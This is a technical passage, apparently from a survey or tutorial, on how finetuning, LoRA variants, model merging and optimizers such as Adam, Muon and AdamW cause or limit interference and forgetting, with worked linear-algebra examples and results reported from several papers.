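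*MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) relies on the weights to identify unseen directions. It decomposes W into its singular components, uses the r smallest to initialise BA, and freezes the rest. Nothing keeps A and B in their initial directions during training. PiSSA, an earlier method, trains the largest components instead.

To measure forgetting, Wang and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics and compared its predictions on Wikipedia text with the base model's. The cross-entropy between the two was 2.54 for MiLoRA, 3.24 for LoRA and 6.07 for PiSSA. (The minimum is the base model's own uncertainty, which is above zero, so the differences are more informative than the ratios.) MiLoRA also did better on mathematics, averaging 40.7% on two tests against 38.7% for LoRA. But in a shorter run, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 64.0% when starting from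 the smallest singular components, 63.2% from randomly chosen ones and 60.7% from the largest, so most of the benefit there came from avoiding the largest components.

In LoRA-Null, Tang and colleagues find the r weakest directions of the old-knowledge inputs, project W onto them, and use the result to initialise BA. They subtract BA from the frozen weights so that the model's outputs are the same at the start. One version trains both matrices, and the other freezes A. With A frozen, Ax stays close to zero for every old-knowledge input x, so changes to B have little effect on the layer's output for x.

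The same property could prevent learning if the finetuning inputs were also weak in the chosen directions. Ax would then be near zero for them too, and the adapter could hardly change the model's responses to the new task. So the method needs directions in which the new inputs have substantial components and the old inputs have almost none.

Tang and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples and then tested how well it still answered factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ Open. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with all adapters at rank 128.

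| Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 52.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Full finetuning | 46.6 | 3.2 | 50.6 |
| LoRA | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| PiSSA | 43.7 | 2.3 | 51.7 |
| MiLoRA | 47.0 | 3.7 | 41.5 |
| Random A, frozen | 45.0 | 3.1 | 35.6 |
| LoRA-Null, both trained | 50.0 | 8.0 | 44.4 |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen | 51.0 | 9.8 | 39.7 |

LoRA-Null lost 1.5 points on TriviaQA with A frozen, while MiLoRA lost 5.5. The control with a random frozen A shows that freezing A does not preserve knowledge by itself. Increasing the rank of LoRA-Null with A frozen from 128 to 235 raised its GSM8K score to 45.0 with almost no further forgetting. After training on code, the same increase in rank improved coding but lowered NQ Open from 12.7 to 11.8, as we would expect if the extra directions carried some old knowledge.

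TriviaQA is a fairer test of LoRA-Null than NQ Open, because NQ Open questions also defined the method's null space, which biases those results in its favor. NQ Open's exact-match scoring is also a problem because it depends on how answers are formatted. On a later model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, finetuning on instructions raised the NQ Open score from 7.8 to between 10 and 16 with every method, which probably reflects better-formatted answers more than new knowledge.

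The training settings also put MiLoRA at a disadvantage. Tang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128, and Wang and colleagues had already found that this combination lowered MiLoRA's GSM8K score from 58.6 to 40.0. The comparison of mathematics scores is therefore unreliable. The comparison of forgetting is less affected, since slower learning would normally make a model forget less.

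On newer models, the advantage is much less clear. After code training, LLaMA-3-8B scored 62.2 on TriviaQA with MiLoRA and 61.8 with the frozen version of LoRA-Null. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the scores were 58.2 and 57.8, and the version of LoRA-Null that trained both matrices scored 53.9. The published version of the work, *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme to Preserve Pre-trained Knowledge* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), argues that inputs are the better guide because they reflect the data and all the earlier layers, while W describes only one layer. It also reports that hidden inputs occupy far fewer effective dimensions than the weights, which leaves more room for harmless changes. The two-dimensional example supports the principle, but 256 factual questions are a small sample of what a language model knows.

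The size of the updates might also explain some of these differences. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* argues that initialising LoRA from singular components improves learning because it makes the updates larger, not because of any knowledge in those components. Forgetting may also depend on size, but measurements from a single attention matrix suggest that direction matters too. Wang and colleagues found that the weight change in that matrix had a size of 45 for MiLoRA, 56 for PiSSA and 68 for LoRA. MiLoRA's change was smaller than LoRA's and it forgot less, but PiSSA's change was also smaller than LoRA's and it forgot far more.

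### Why the strongest directions of the weights survive

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* examines which directions of a pretrained weight matrix survive finetuning. The researchers compared each singular vector before finetuning with the one of the same rank afterwards, in language models, vision models and models of brain recordings. The leading vectors hardly turned, while those further down the ranking and those in deeper layers turned more. When they replaced the finetuned singular vectors in BERT, an older language model, with the pretrained ones and kept the finetuned singular values, performance hardly changed. It dropped clearly when they used random vectors instead.

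A leading singular vector can stay almost still while the layer's responses change, so its stability doesn't show that its direction is unseen. For example, if a layer's weight matrix has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), adding a weight change with rows (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0) turns the leading input singular vector by about 0.6 degrees. If the pretrained rows were (1, 0) and (0, 0.9), the same weight change would turn it by about 32 degrees. The layer's response to any given input changes identically in both cases, but the vector turns less in the first because the pretrained singular values are large and far apart.

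The paper's main explanation is similar. The leading vectors survive mostly because finetuning updates are small compared with the pretrained weights. In some cases the update was as large as the weights, but the leading vectors still survived because the update pointed along them. In those cases, finetuning strengthened or weakened the layer's response in its strongest directions rather than leaving it unchanged.

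One of the paper's experiments separates this kind of stability from the null space of the inputs. The researchers finetuned a small image model on the same photographs with either true or random labels, and its singular vectors turned much further with the random labels. The first layer's unseen directions were the same in both cases because its inputs were the same. The researchers take the result as evidence that stability depends on a meaningful task. But random labels also keep the model's errors large for longer, which could turn the vectors further simply by producing larger updates.

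They also deleted singular components, starting with the smallest, and on some language tasks could remove over 90% of them with negligible effect. This seems to support MiLoRA's choice of directions, but it doesn't show that training those components would also have little effect. If the layer's response in some direction is 0.01 per unit of input, deleting it changes little. But finetuning could raise that response to 1, and any input from earlier training with a large component in that direction would then produce a very different output.

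### A component that every input shares

The hidden inputs of a language model often share a large component, whatever the text is about. Suppose a finetuning input is (3, 1, 0) and an input from an unrelated task is (3, 0, 1). The parts that differ, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are orthogonal, but the full vectors have a dot product of 9. The finetuning input's dot product with itself is 10, so a gradient step that raises the response to it by 1 also raises the response to the other input by 0.9.

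The shared component acts much like a bias. If some examples push an output up and others push it down, their effects along the shared direction largely cancel, but if they all push the same way, the change reaches every input. This may partly explain why a model finetuned on documents about cakes gives "cake" a higher score in unrelated text.

Whether a direction is unseen depends on the average square of the inputs along it, without subtracting the mean first. Suppose the first entry of every input is 3. The λ in the learning formula is the average square, which is 9, so finetuning learns quickly in the first direction. The ordinary variance is zero because it subtracts the mean, which would make the same direction look unseen.

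### Features that overlap

Many researchers who study model internals think that a layer represents far more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is something like "this text is in French" or "this word is a surname". They call this superposition. These features' directions cannot all be orthogonal, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions.

The smallest case has three features in a plane, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If the finetuning data contains only the first feature and finetuning raises the response to it by 1, the responses to the two unseen features each fall by ½.

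Overlaps can be much smaller in a larger space. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/64, so training on one feature barely affects another. But the effects of many features add up. If the weight change contains 1,000 random feature directions, each with a strength of 1 and a random sign, the response to a feature outside the set typically shifts by about 0.5. Once the data contain 4,096 independent feature directions, they span the whole space, even if the model represents 100,000 features and most of them never appeared in the data. A concept's absence from the finetuning data therefore doesn't make its direction unseen.

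### The embedding table

The exact notion works in one part of a language model, the input embedding table, as it does in the two-dimensional examples. The table stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary. We can treat it as a weight matrix whose input has a 1 in the position of the current token and 0 everywhere else, so the inputs for any two different tokens are orthogonal. If a token never appears in the finetuning data, its input is exactly unseen, and plain gradient steps leave its vector unchanged.

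The average squared component of the inputs along a token's direction, λ, equals the token's frequency, so a token that makes up 0.1% of the data has λ = 0.001. Rare tokens are therefore nearly unseen in the same sense as low-variance directions.

This protection disappears in models with tied embeddings, which use the same table to read input tokens and to score possible next tokens. During scoring, the backward signal for an incorrect token is its probability, which is never exactly zero, so every training example pushes the vector of every absent token slightly away from the current hidden input. At an average probability of 0.00001, a million training tokens push a vector as hard in total as ten tokens would at a probability of 1.

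When the input and output embeddings have separate tables, a token absent from the finetuning data keeps its input vector, but this guarantees only that the first step of the computation is unchanged. The vector then enters the first transformer block, whose weights have changed, and there it can overlap with the vectors of tokens that did appear in the data.

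## When learning one task disturbs another

Suppose a model handles task A well and we finetune it on task B. Let ΔW_B be the resulting change to one of its weight matrices, and let x_A be a hidden input that this matrix receives on task A. Finetuning adds ΔW_B x_A to the layer's output on x_A, and this term is the interference at that layer. As for any input, adding up the gradient steps gives

ΔW_B x_A = −Σₜ ηₜ(xₜ·x_A)δₜ,

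where the sum runs over B's inputs. If x_A is orthogonal to all of them, the interference is zero whatever B's labels are. (Methods that protect old tasks by projection, such as that of Saha and colleagues, aim for exactly this.) Otherwise the interference also depends on the backward signals, and so on how wrong the model was about B. A model that already does B well will hardly disturb A, even if the two tasks have the same inputs.

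### Orthogonal weight changes can still interfere

Computing ΔW_B x_A requires inputs from task A. Researchers who have only the weights often compare ΔW_A with ΔW_B instead, using the inner product of the two matrices (the dot product of all their entries) or the cosine of the angle between them. For the rank-one changes δ_A x_Aᵀ and δ_B x_Bᵀ, the inner product is

(δ_A·δ_B)(x_A·x_B).

The inner product of the two weight changes is zero if either factor is zero, but only a zero in the second factor, the inner product of the inputs, prevents interference. Suppose both tasks use the input (1, 0), with δ_A = (1, 0) and δ_B = (0, 1). The two weight changes have no nonzero entry in common, so their inner product is zero. Yet a step on B with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the layer's output on A's input by (0, −0.1). If the second output was already right for task A, this step makes it wrong.

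Orthogonal weight changes do give a weaker guarantee, that B's step leaves A's loss unchanged to first order. The step changes A's loss by approximately δ_A·(ΔW_B x_A) = −η(δ_A·δ_B)(x_A·x_B), which is zero when the inner product of the two weight changes is zero. This guarantee is least informative when A is well learned, because δ_A is then close to zero and so is the first-order change, whatever task B is. The damage comes from the second-order term, which for half the squared error is ½‖ΔW_B x_A‖². This term depends on the size of the interference, which the inner product doesn't determine.

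Over a whole finetuning run, the inner product of ΔW_A and ΔW_B is the sum of such products over every pair of inputs. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so the tasks can interfere a lot even when the cosine between ΔW_A and ΔW_B is zero.

### Two tasks in sequence

For linear regression, we can calculate exactly how much a second task damages the first. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, train a linear model on one task after another, each until its loss is zero, and assume that some weights w* fit all the tasks at once. By the theorem for a single finetuning run, task t turns the weights w_{t−1} into P⊥_t w_{t−1} + P_t w*, where P_t projects onto the span of that task's inputs. Subtracting w* from both sides gives

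w_t − w* = P⊥_t(w_{t−1} − w*).

Each task removes the part of the remaining gap that lies in the span of its own inputs. After k tasks, the gap is a product of projections applied to the original one:

w_k − w* = P⊥_k ⋯ P⊥_2 P⊥_1(w_0 − w*).

A projection never makes a vector longer, so the weights never get further from w*, but the error on an earlier task can still rise. For example, suppose w* is (4, 1) for the layer with pretrained weights (2, 1). Training on the input (1, 1) with label 5 moves the weights to (3, 2). Training next on (1, 0) with label 4 moves them to (4, 2). The distance to w* has fallen from 2 to 1.41 and then to 1, but the response to (1, 1) is now 6 instead of 5.

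To see how this depends on the angle, let the two tasks have one input each, x₁ and x₂, both of length 1 and separated by an angle θ. Write x₂ = cos θ x₁ + sin θ u, where u is a unit vector orthogonal to x₁. After the first task, the gap w₁ − w* has no component along x₁. The model's error on x₂ is therefore g sin θ, where g is the component of the original gap along u. The second task corrects this error by moving the weights along x₂, and a share cos θ of the correction reaches x₁. The squared error on the first task is

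g² cos²θ sin²θ.

| Angle θ | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos²θ sin²θ | 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 |

Learning the second task damages performance on the first most when the angle between the tasks is 45°, because the model still has something to learn and much of what it learns affects the first task. At 90°, nothing it learns affects the first task, and at 0°, it has nothing left to learn from the second.

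Comparing two tasks with many inputs requires several angles, called the principal angles between their subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among vectors orthogonal to those already chosen. Evron and colleagues prove that learning the second task leaves the first intact for every possible w* exactly when each principal angle is 0° or 90°. They note that this agrees with earlier experiments on neural networks, where forgetting was small when the tasks were very similar or very different.

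### Conflicting labels

Similar tasks disturb each other little only if one set of weights can fit both. Let r be the model's error on x₂ just before it trains on the second task. Removing that error changes the response to x₁ by r cos θ in magnitude, so the squared error on the first task becomes r² cos²θ. If one set of weights can fit both tasks, r shrinks with sin θ as the inputs become more alike, but if the labels conflict, r can stay large, and the error on the first task is then greatest at θ = 0°.

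Suppose the second task in the example repeats the input (1, 1) but changes the label from 5 to 1. After the model learns the new label, its squared error on the old one is 16. A similar conflict occurs when a language model learns to answer questions in English and then learns to answer the same questions in French.

Two inputs that are not parallel always have a common solution w*, whatever their labels, but it may be very far from the starting weights. For unit inputs 5° apart with labels 5 and 1, the shortest w* has a length of about 46. Training on the first input from zero weights, and then on the second, leaves a squared error of 15.7 on the first, almost as much as if the inputs had been identical. Evron and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the length of w*. Training on the second input is certain to leave the first undisturbed, regardless of the labels, only when the two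 inputs are orthogonal.

### Longer sequences and repeated tasks

With more than two tasks, forgetting can become almost total, even when they all share a solution. Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the average squared error over the tasks seen so far, and scale the inputs and w* so that forgetting is at most 1. They construct a sequence in which consecutive tasks are similar, so training on each one moves the weights only slightly closer to w*. Most of the tasks lie close to the first and almost at right angles to the last. The small steps add up, and by the end the weights give wrong answers on most of the earlier tasks.

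Coming back to old tasks prevents this. The table gives the worst case after k training runs, counting repeats, for inputs with d dimensions.

| Order of tasks | Worst-case forgetting |
|---|---|
| k different tasks, once each | 1, minus at most a constant times 1/√k |
| Two tasks, alternating | About 1/(2e(k − 1)) |
| T ≥ 3 tasks in a fixed cycle | At most T²/√k and at most T²(d − r_max)/(2k) |
| Tasks drawn at random | At most 9(d − r_avg)/k on average |

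Here r_max and r_avg are the largest and the average number of independent inputs in a task. The bounds for a fixed cycle apply after more than T cycles. The bound for random order does not depend on the number of tasks, and random order also did better than a fixed cycle in a simulation with 128 tasks.

Repetition also changes which tasks are hardest to combine. With two alternating tasks, forgetting after k runs is at most ½(cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ, where θ is the principal angle that makes this largest. After one pass through both tasks, the worst angle is 45° and the bound is 0.125. After ten passes, the worst angle is about 13° and the bound is 0.009. Tasks at a small angle cause each other little forgetting at first, but each run also moves the weights only slightly closer to w*, so the forgetting takes longer to disappear.

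These bounds are better evidence that forgetting eventually fades than of how long it lasts. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and tasks that span 3,000 dimensions on average, the bound for random order exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the model has completed nearly 10,000 training runs.

### Merging as a test in real networks

Model merging provides a more direct test of interference in real networks. Developers take several specialists, which are models finetuned from the same pretrained model on different tasks, and add their weight changes to the pretrained weights. For two specialists, the merged matrix is W + c(ΔW_A + ΔW_B), where the coefficient c is 1 for a sum and ½ for an average. If the layer receives the same x_A as in specialist A, its output differs from the specialist's by

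(c − 1)ΔW_A x_A + cΔW_B x_A.

With c = 1, only the interference remains. With c = ½, the interference is half as large, but the layer also loses half of what it learned about A. So if the tasks' inputs are orthogonal, the sum (c = 1) reproduces both specialists exactly and the average (c = ½) does not. If the two weight changes are identical, the average reproduces both specialists exactly and the sum does not, because it applies the same change twice. So whether overlap helps or hurts a merge depends partly on how we combine the weights.

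Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, try to choose merged weights that keep interference small, without using any training data. Their method, WUDI-Merging, can use the rows of ΔW in place of the finetuning inputs because the rows lie in the span of those inputs.

Hidden inputs change during training as earlier layers change, but Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on how far they move. Between two training steps, an example's hidden input moves by at most CG times the sum of the learning rates in between, where G limits the size of the gradients and C limits how strongly the hidden input responds to changes in earlier weights. When that sum is small, each example produces almost the same hidden input throughout, so each row of ΔW is close to a weighted sum of the final hidden inputs.

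For each layer, WUDI-Merging then looks for the merged change ΔW_m that minimises

Σᵢ ‖(ΔW_m − ΔWᵢ)ΔWᵢᵀ‖² / ‖ΔWᵢ‖².

ΔW_m − ΔWᵢ is the difference between the merged layer and specialist i. The formula applies this difference to every row of ΔWᵢ, as if the rows were inputs from task i, and adds up the squared results. Dividing by ‖ΔWᵢ‖² balances the tasks. Suppose two specialists, each with one output, have the weight changes (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first changes its response to (1, 0) by 1, and the second changes its response to (1, 1) by 2. The sum of the weight changes, (2, 1), would change these responses by 2 and 3, and their average, (1, ½), by 1 and 1.5. The merged change (1, 1) matches both specialists, so the formula equals zero.

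Cheng and colleagues merged eight image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The table shows average accuracy for a smaller version of CLIP (ViT-B/32) and a larger one (ViT-L/14).

| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Scaled sum of weight changes (task arithmetic) | 69.1 | 84.5 |
| Best earlier method without data | 76.3 | 87.5 |
| WUDI-Merging | 85.2 | 92.6 |
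| One model trained on all eight tasks | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Eight separate specialists | 90.8 | 94.2 |

These are large gains for a method that takes two minutes on the smaller model. When the researchers replaced the rows of ΔW with random vectors, the merged model did poorly, so the directions in ΔW contain useful information about the tasks.

It is less clear that this is because the rows represent the inputs well. The lemma implies that the rows of ΔW lie near the span of the inputs, but the method also needs the inputs to lie near the span of the rows. An input that the model already handled correctly adds nothing to ΔW, so a merge could change the model's output on it without affecting the formula. Cheng and colleagues' full bound has a second term for such inputs, which penalises the size of ΔW_m − ΔWᵢ. They leave this term out of the final objective because its coefficient is hard to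 choose, and rely on gradient descent to keep the difference small.

The hidden inputs are also not very stable. Cheng and colleagues compared each layer's inputs in the pretrained and finetuned models and called them highly consistent because one minus the cosine was below 0.4 in most layers. But 0.4 means a cosine of 0.6, or an angle of 53°. At that angle, the component of the finetuned input orthogonal to the pretrained one is 80% as long as the finetuned input itself.

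Results on language models are more mixed. In a merge of three 13-billion-parameter specialists, WUDI-Merging had the best average, keeping 91.5% of the specialists' own scores, compared with 87.2% for the second-best method. On HumanEval, a programming test, WUDI-Merging kept only 58.3%, while that method kept 80%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that language tasks are harder to merge because their inputs overlap more than those of image tasks, as we would expect if all text shares a large component.

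Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, where they used the method to merge versions of Qwen2.5-7B specialized for mathematics and programming. The method diverged in all four configurations, with average scores of about 30% on six tests, compared with 68% for the pretrained model. The weight changes in these specialized models were unusually large. The lemma's bound grows with the total amount of training, so it guarantees little in such a case.

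### What predicts a failed merge

Several studies from 2026 looked for measurements that predict whether a merge will fail, and found that the angle between weight changes is a poor predictor. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged groups of eight specialists with five methods. The cosine of this angle and three other measures of conflict between weights had almost no correlation with the damage, and the choice of tasks mattered far more than the choice of method. In Qwen2.5-7B, four of the five methods lowered accuracy on a sentiment test from 96% to about 94%, but lowered accuracy on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, from 79% to between 17% and 23%.

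The damage correlated strongly with differences between the specialists' hidden representations. Cao and colleagues explain this geometrically. A merged model produces one hidden vector where its specialists produce several, and one vector cannot be close to all of them if they are far apart. Cao and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if the vectors have d dimensions and the greatest distance between any two is Δ, no weighted average of the specialists can guarantee a squared error below Δ²d/(2(d + 1)). With one dimension and two specialists, the best point is halfway between their vectors, and the bound is Δ²/4.

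Tasks with different inputs are not necessarily hard to merge. Two specialists can have very different hidden representations because they respond differently to the same input. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) found that pairs merged somewhat better when the main input directions of their weight changes overlapped more. It also found that similar gradients predicted success better than this overlap did, and that the best predictors varied between merging methods. Overlapping tasks that need the same change can share it, as in the regression example at 0°, so more overlap does not always cause more interference. Averaging gives such tasks a further advantage.

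Some studies use the word "interference" differently. *GRAM* (Wu and Pan, 2026) defines "subspace interference" by the output directions of the weight changes, as what a task loses when a merge forces its update into a small set of output directions shared with other tasks. Wu and Pan get better results by grouping tasks with similar output directions and merging each group separately. This measure is useful if the merged update must have low rank, but it doesn't measure ΔW_B x_A, which depends on the overlap of inputs.

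The most negative result concerns another quantity. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, ran the same prompt through the pretrained model, the two specialists and their merge, and computed a cross-term at each layer:

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0,

where the four terms are the hidden states of the merge, the two specialists and the pretrained model. This is the part of the merge's behaviour that the two separate changes do not add up to. In merges whose programming ability had collapsed, Zhu subtracted the entire cross-term from the hidden states, and the scores did not recover. In a larger model, tested on mathematics and programming, removing it recovered at most 4% of the loss.

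So the cross-term does not cause the collapse, but this says little against the formula ΔW_B x_A. For a single linear layer with a fixed input x, the cross-term is always zero, since

(W + ΔW_A + ΔW_B)x − (W + ΔW_A)x − (W + ΔW_B)x + Wx = 0.

Interference in the layer can still be arbitrarily large. Zhu counts ΔW_B x_A as part of the separate effect of B, and concludes that the separate effects cause the collapse. The distance between the merged model's hidden states and the specialist's, which does include ΔW_B x_A, ranked merging methods correctly or nearly so in the collapsed merges. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because there were only four methods to rank.

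Zhu found a serious problem with measuring interference from a model's output probabilities. Putting the same programming prompts inside an instruction template reduced the measured interference from 6.9% to 0.3%. The measure divides by each specialist's own effect on the output, and the template made that effect about 13 times larger, while the absolute interference did not shrink much.

The size of a change may explain many failures better than its direction. Lee and colleagues studied 22 merges, of which 7 did serious damage and 15 were harmless. They estimated how much disturbance each merge would add from the variance of each weight's change across the specialists. A threshold on this score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. They set the threshold using nine of the merges, then predicted the outcomes of the other 13 and one additional merge before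 testing them. They were right about 12 of the 14.

Yet the size of the weight changes alone perfectly separated the destructive merges from the harmless ones across all 22 merges. Destructive merges often showed less disagreement in direction than harmless ones. The score missed two destructive merges, both of which combined large updates that were nearly the same. One merged a programming specialist with its own instruction-tuned version and averaged 39%, compared with 68% for the pretrained model. Conflict between tasks does not easily explain this drop. Lee and colleagues applied only half of the averaged update, and only to some of the matrices in each block, so a large change that worked as a whole may have failed when they applied part of it.

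A prediction closer to ΔW_B x_A works better than the angle if it is computed at the right place. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) estimate how task A's outputs would change if the weights moved slightly along task B's weight change. This extends the layer formula to the whole network by including effects that pass from one layer to the next. They tested the estimate on 30 ordered pairs of image tasks, adding 40% of B's weight change to the specialist for A. The predicted loss of accuracy correlated with the actual loss at 0.75, compared with 0.12 for the cosine between the weight changes.

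These figures were estimated at specialist A's weights. When Hidekel and Raviv estimated the change in outputs at the pretrained weights instead, their prediction was almost orthogonal to the real change. With 20% of B's weight change, the average cosine between the two was 0.12, compared with 0.95 at the specialist's weights. The difference appeared within the first few dozen steps of finetuning, when the weights had moved at most a fifth of their eventual distance. In small tests on language models, the estimate at the pretrained weights was also worse, though still somewhat informative.

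Even the better estimate is accurate only for small changes to the weights. For complete merges, its cosine with the real change fell to between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the merging method. Making a second estimate halfway along the path from the specialist to the merge raised the cosine to at least 0.96. In a single linear layer, it would not matter where the estimate was made, because adding ΔW_B changes the output by ΔW_B x_A whatever the starting weights.

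## How closely real weight changes follow the inputs

Developers seldom finetune language models with plain gradient steps. Most use Adam, often with weight decay, and many train LoRA adapters instead of full matrices. The proof that ΔW P⊥ = 0 does not cover any of these methods. For each, we can work out which input directions the weights can move along, and recent measurements show how far real weight changes differ from those plain gradient descent would produce.

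### Optimizers that stay in the span

An optimizer that only scales and adds gradients keeps the rows of ΔW in the span of the inputs. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) applies this argument to momentum and several related methods.

Muon, which some developers use to pretrain very large models, changes the gradient much more but also stays in the span. As Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) explain in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, it collects the gradients in a momentum matrix M and then sets all of M's nonzero singular values to approximately 1. If M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the output and input singular vectors and Σ the singular values, the step is proportional to

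UVᵀ = (MMᵀ)^(−½)M.

The factor in brackets multiplies M from the left, so each row of the result is a linear combination of the rows of M and lies in their span.

Muon removes the weaker protection that gradient descent gives to directions the inputs barely use. Suppose M has a singular value of 1 along one input direction and 0.001 along another. A gradient step would move the weights 1,000 times as far along the first direction, but Muon moves them about equally far along both. In a language model, the finetuning inputs use almost every direction at least slightly, so losing this protection probably matters more than the exact guarantee for unused directions.

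Staying in the span hasn't made Muon a better choice for finetuning. Qu and colleagues finetuned all the weights of Llama 2-7B on mathematics and got 57.4% on GSM8K with Muon, compared with 61.7% with Adam. Llama's developers had pretrained the model with Adam, and Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to this mismatch, which they argue disrupts pretrained knowledge. With LoRA, both optimizers reached 59.6%.

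### Why Adam leaves the span

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It corrects both for starting at zero, then moves the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸. On the first step, the corrected m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value, so every weight with a gradient well above ε in size moves by almost exactly η.

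For the input (2, 1), Adam's first step therefore points along (1, 1) or the opposite way, like the sign-only steps in the earlier example. We can split this direction into its seen and unseen parts:

(1, 1) = 0.6 × (2, 1) − 0.2 × (1, −2).

The unseen part makes up 10% of the step's squared length. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a negative δ, both weights rise by 0.1, and the response to (1, −2) falls by 0.1.

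Further training does not necessarily fix this. Qu and colleagues train a layer with sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The layer starts from zero weights and trains on one input x with target y, using step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. Sign descent converges to y sign(x)ᵀ/‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x. Gradient descent and Muon without momentum both converge to yxᵀ/‖x‖².

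In finetuning, the same formulas give ΔW if we replace y with the gap between the target and the pretrained output. If that gap is 3 for the input (2, 1), sign descent changes the weights by (1, 1) and Muon changes them by (1.2, 0.6). Both correct the output exactly, but sign descent also lowers the response to (1, −2) by 1.

The unseen part can be larger in a wide layer. If the entries of x follow a normal distribution, about 64% of the squared length of sign(x) lies along x and the other 36% in unseen directions. A few very large entries lower the share along x. If one of 4,096 entries is 100 and all the others are 1 or −1, the share is only 30%.

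This happens because Adam treats each weight separately, so its step depends on the choice of coordinate axes. In *LDAdam*, Robert, Safaryan and colleagues (2024) call this property anisotropy. If we rotated the axes so that one of them pointed along (2, 1), the gradient would have only one nonzero entry, and Adam's step would stay in the span. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) proves that AdaGrad, an earlier optimizer, stays in the span of the data when it rescales gradients with a full matrix. The more common version of AdaGrad uses only the diagonal of that matrix, which gives each weight its own scale, so its step depends on the axes as Adam's does and the guarantee fails.

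Even Adam leaves the weights unchanged along an unseen direction that coincides with an axis, because a weight whose gradient is always zero never moves. In an untied input embedding table, each token has its own axis, so Adam without weight decay doesn't change the vectors of absent tokens. There is no reason to expect unseen directions in hidden layers to line up with the axes, which is why Adam-NSCL, a method for protecting earlier tasks, projects the step after Adam has computed it.

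### Weight decay and a theorem about AdamW

AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the strength of the decay. If we add the same decay to plain gradient descent, the weights in unseen directions after t steps are

W_t P⊥ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ W₀P⊥,

where W₀ is the pretrained matrix. The layer still responds to these directions in the same pattern, but more weakly. The effect is small in a short run. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the response shrinks by 0.1%. In LoRA training, the decay acts on A and B instead of W₀, so it pulls the model back toward its pretrained weights.

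Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Subspace Networks* that AdamW's steps can return to the span late in training. They wanted to confine weight matrices to a small subspace so that computers training a model together over ordinary internet connections would exchange less data. Their theorem assumes that the rows of every gradient lie in one fixed subspace and that the squared gradient entries follow a sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as in a normal distribution. As the scale of this distribution goes to zero, the share of AdamW's step outside the subspace, leaving weight decay aside, also goes to zero with high probability.

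The proof works because only the division by √v + ε can move a step out of the subspace. If the divisors within a row differ by at most a factor of Γ, the part of the step outside the subspace is at most (Γ − 1)/2 times as long as the whole step. For the input (2, 1), Γ is 2 on the first step, so the limit is 50% of the step's length, and the actual figure is 32%. As the gradients shrink, √v becomes negligible beside ε, so all the divisors approach ε and Adam turns into ordinary momentum.

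Finetuning is unlikely to reach this limit. With ε at 10⁻⁸, the gradient entries would have to fall well below that value, but training on small random batches keeps them noisy. The theorem also constrains only the late steps, so anything the early steps added outside the span stays in ΔW unless something removes it.

The assumption of a fixed subspace is also doubtful for a whole network. Ramasinghe and colleagues support it by showing that a few directions dominate each gradient, but these directions could change from step to step. In their own training method, they change AdamW so that all the weights in a row have the same divisor. This keeps the step exactly in the subspace without relying on the theorem.

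A companion theorem shows that weight decay eventually removes everything outside the subspace, whatever the starting weights. This is useful for compression, but in finetuning it would slowly erase the pretrained responses that P⊥ picks out. At the peak learning rate and weight decay that Ramasinghe and colleagues used, such a response would take about 330,000 steps to fall to 37% of its original size.

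### LoRA adds random input directions

LoRA breaks the exact result even with plain gradient steps. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the layer's weights are W₀ + BA, where B starts at zero and A starts at a random matrix A₀. The gradient for A is Bᵀδxᵀ, which is zero on the first step because B is zero. The gradient for B is δ(A₀x)ᵀ. After one step, then, B = −ηδxᵀA₀ᵀ and the weight change is

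ΔW = −ηδxᵀA₀ᵀA₀.

The response to another input q changes by

ΔWq = −η(A₀x · A₀q)δ.

In full finetuning, the bracket would contain x·q. LoRA takes the dot product of the two inputs after A₀ has transformed them, and A₀ doesn't keep orthogonal vectors orthogonal.

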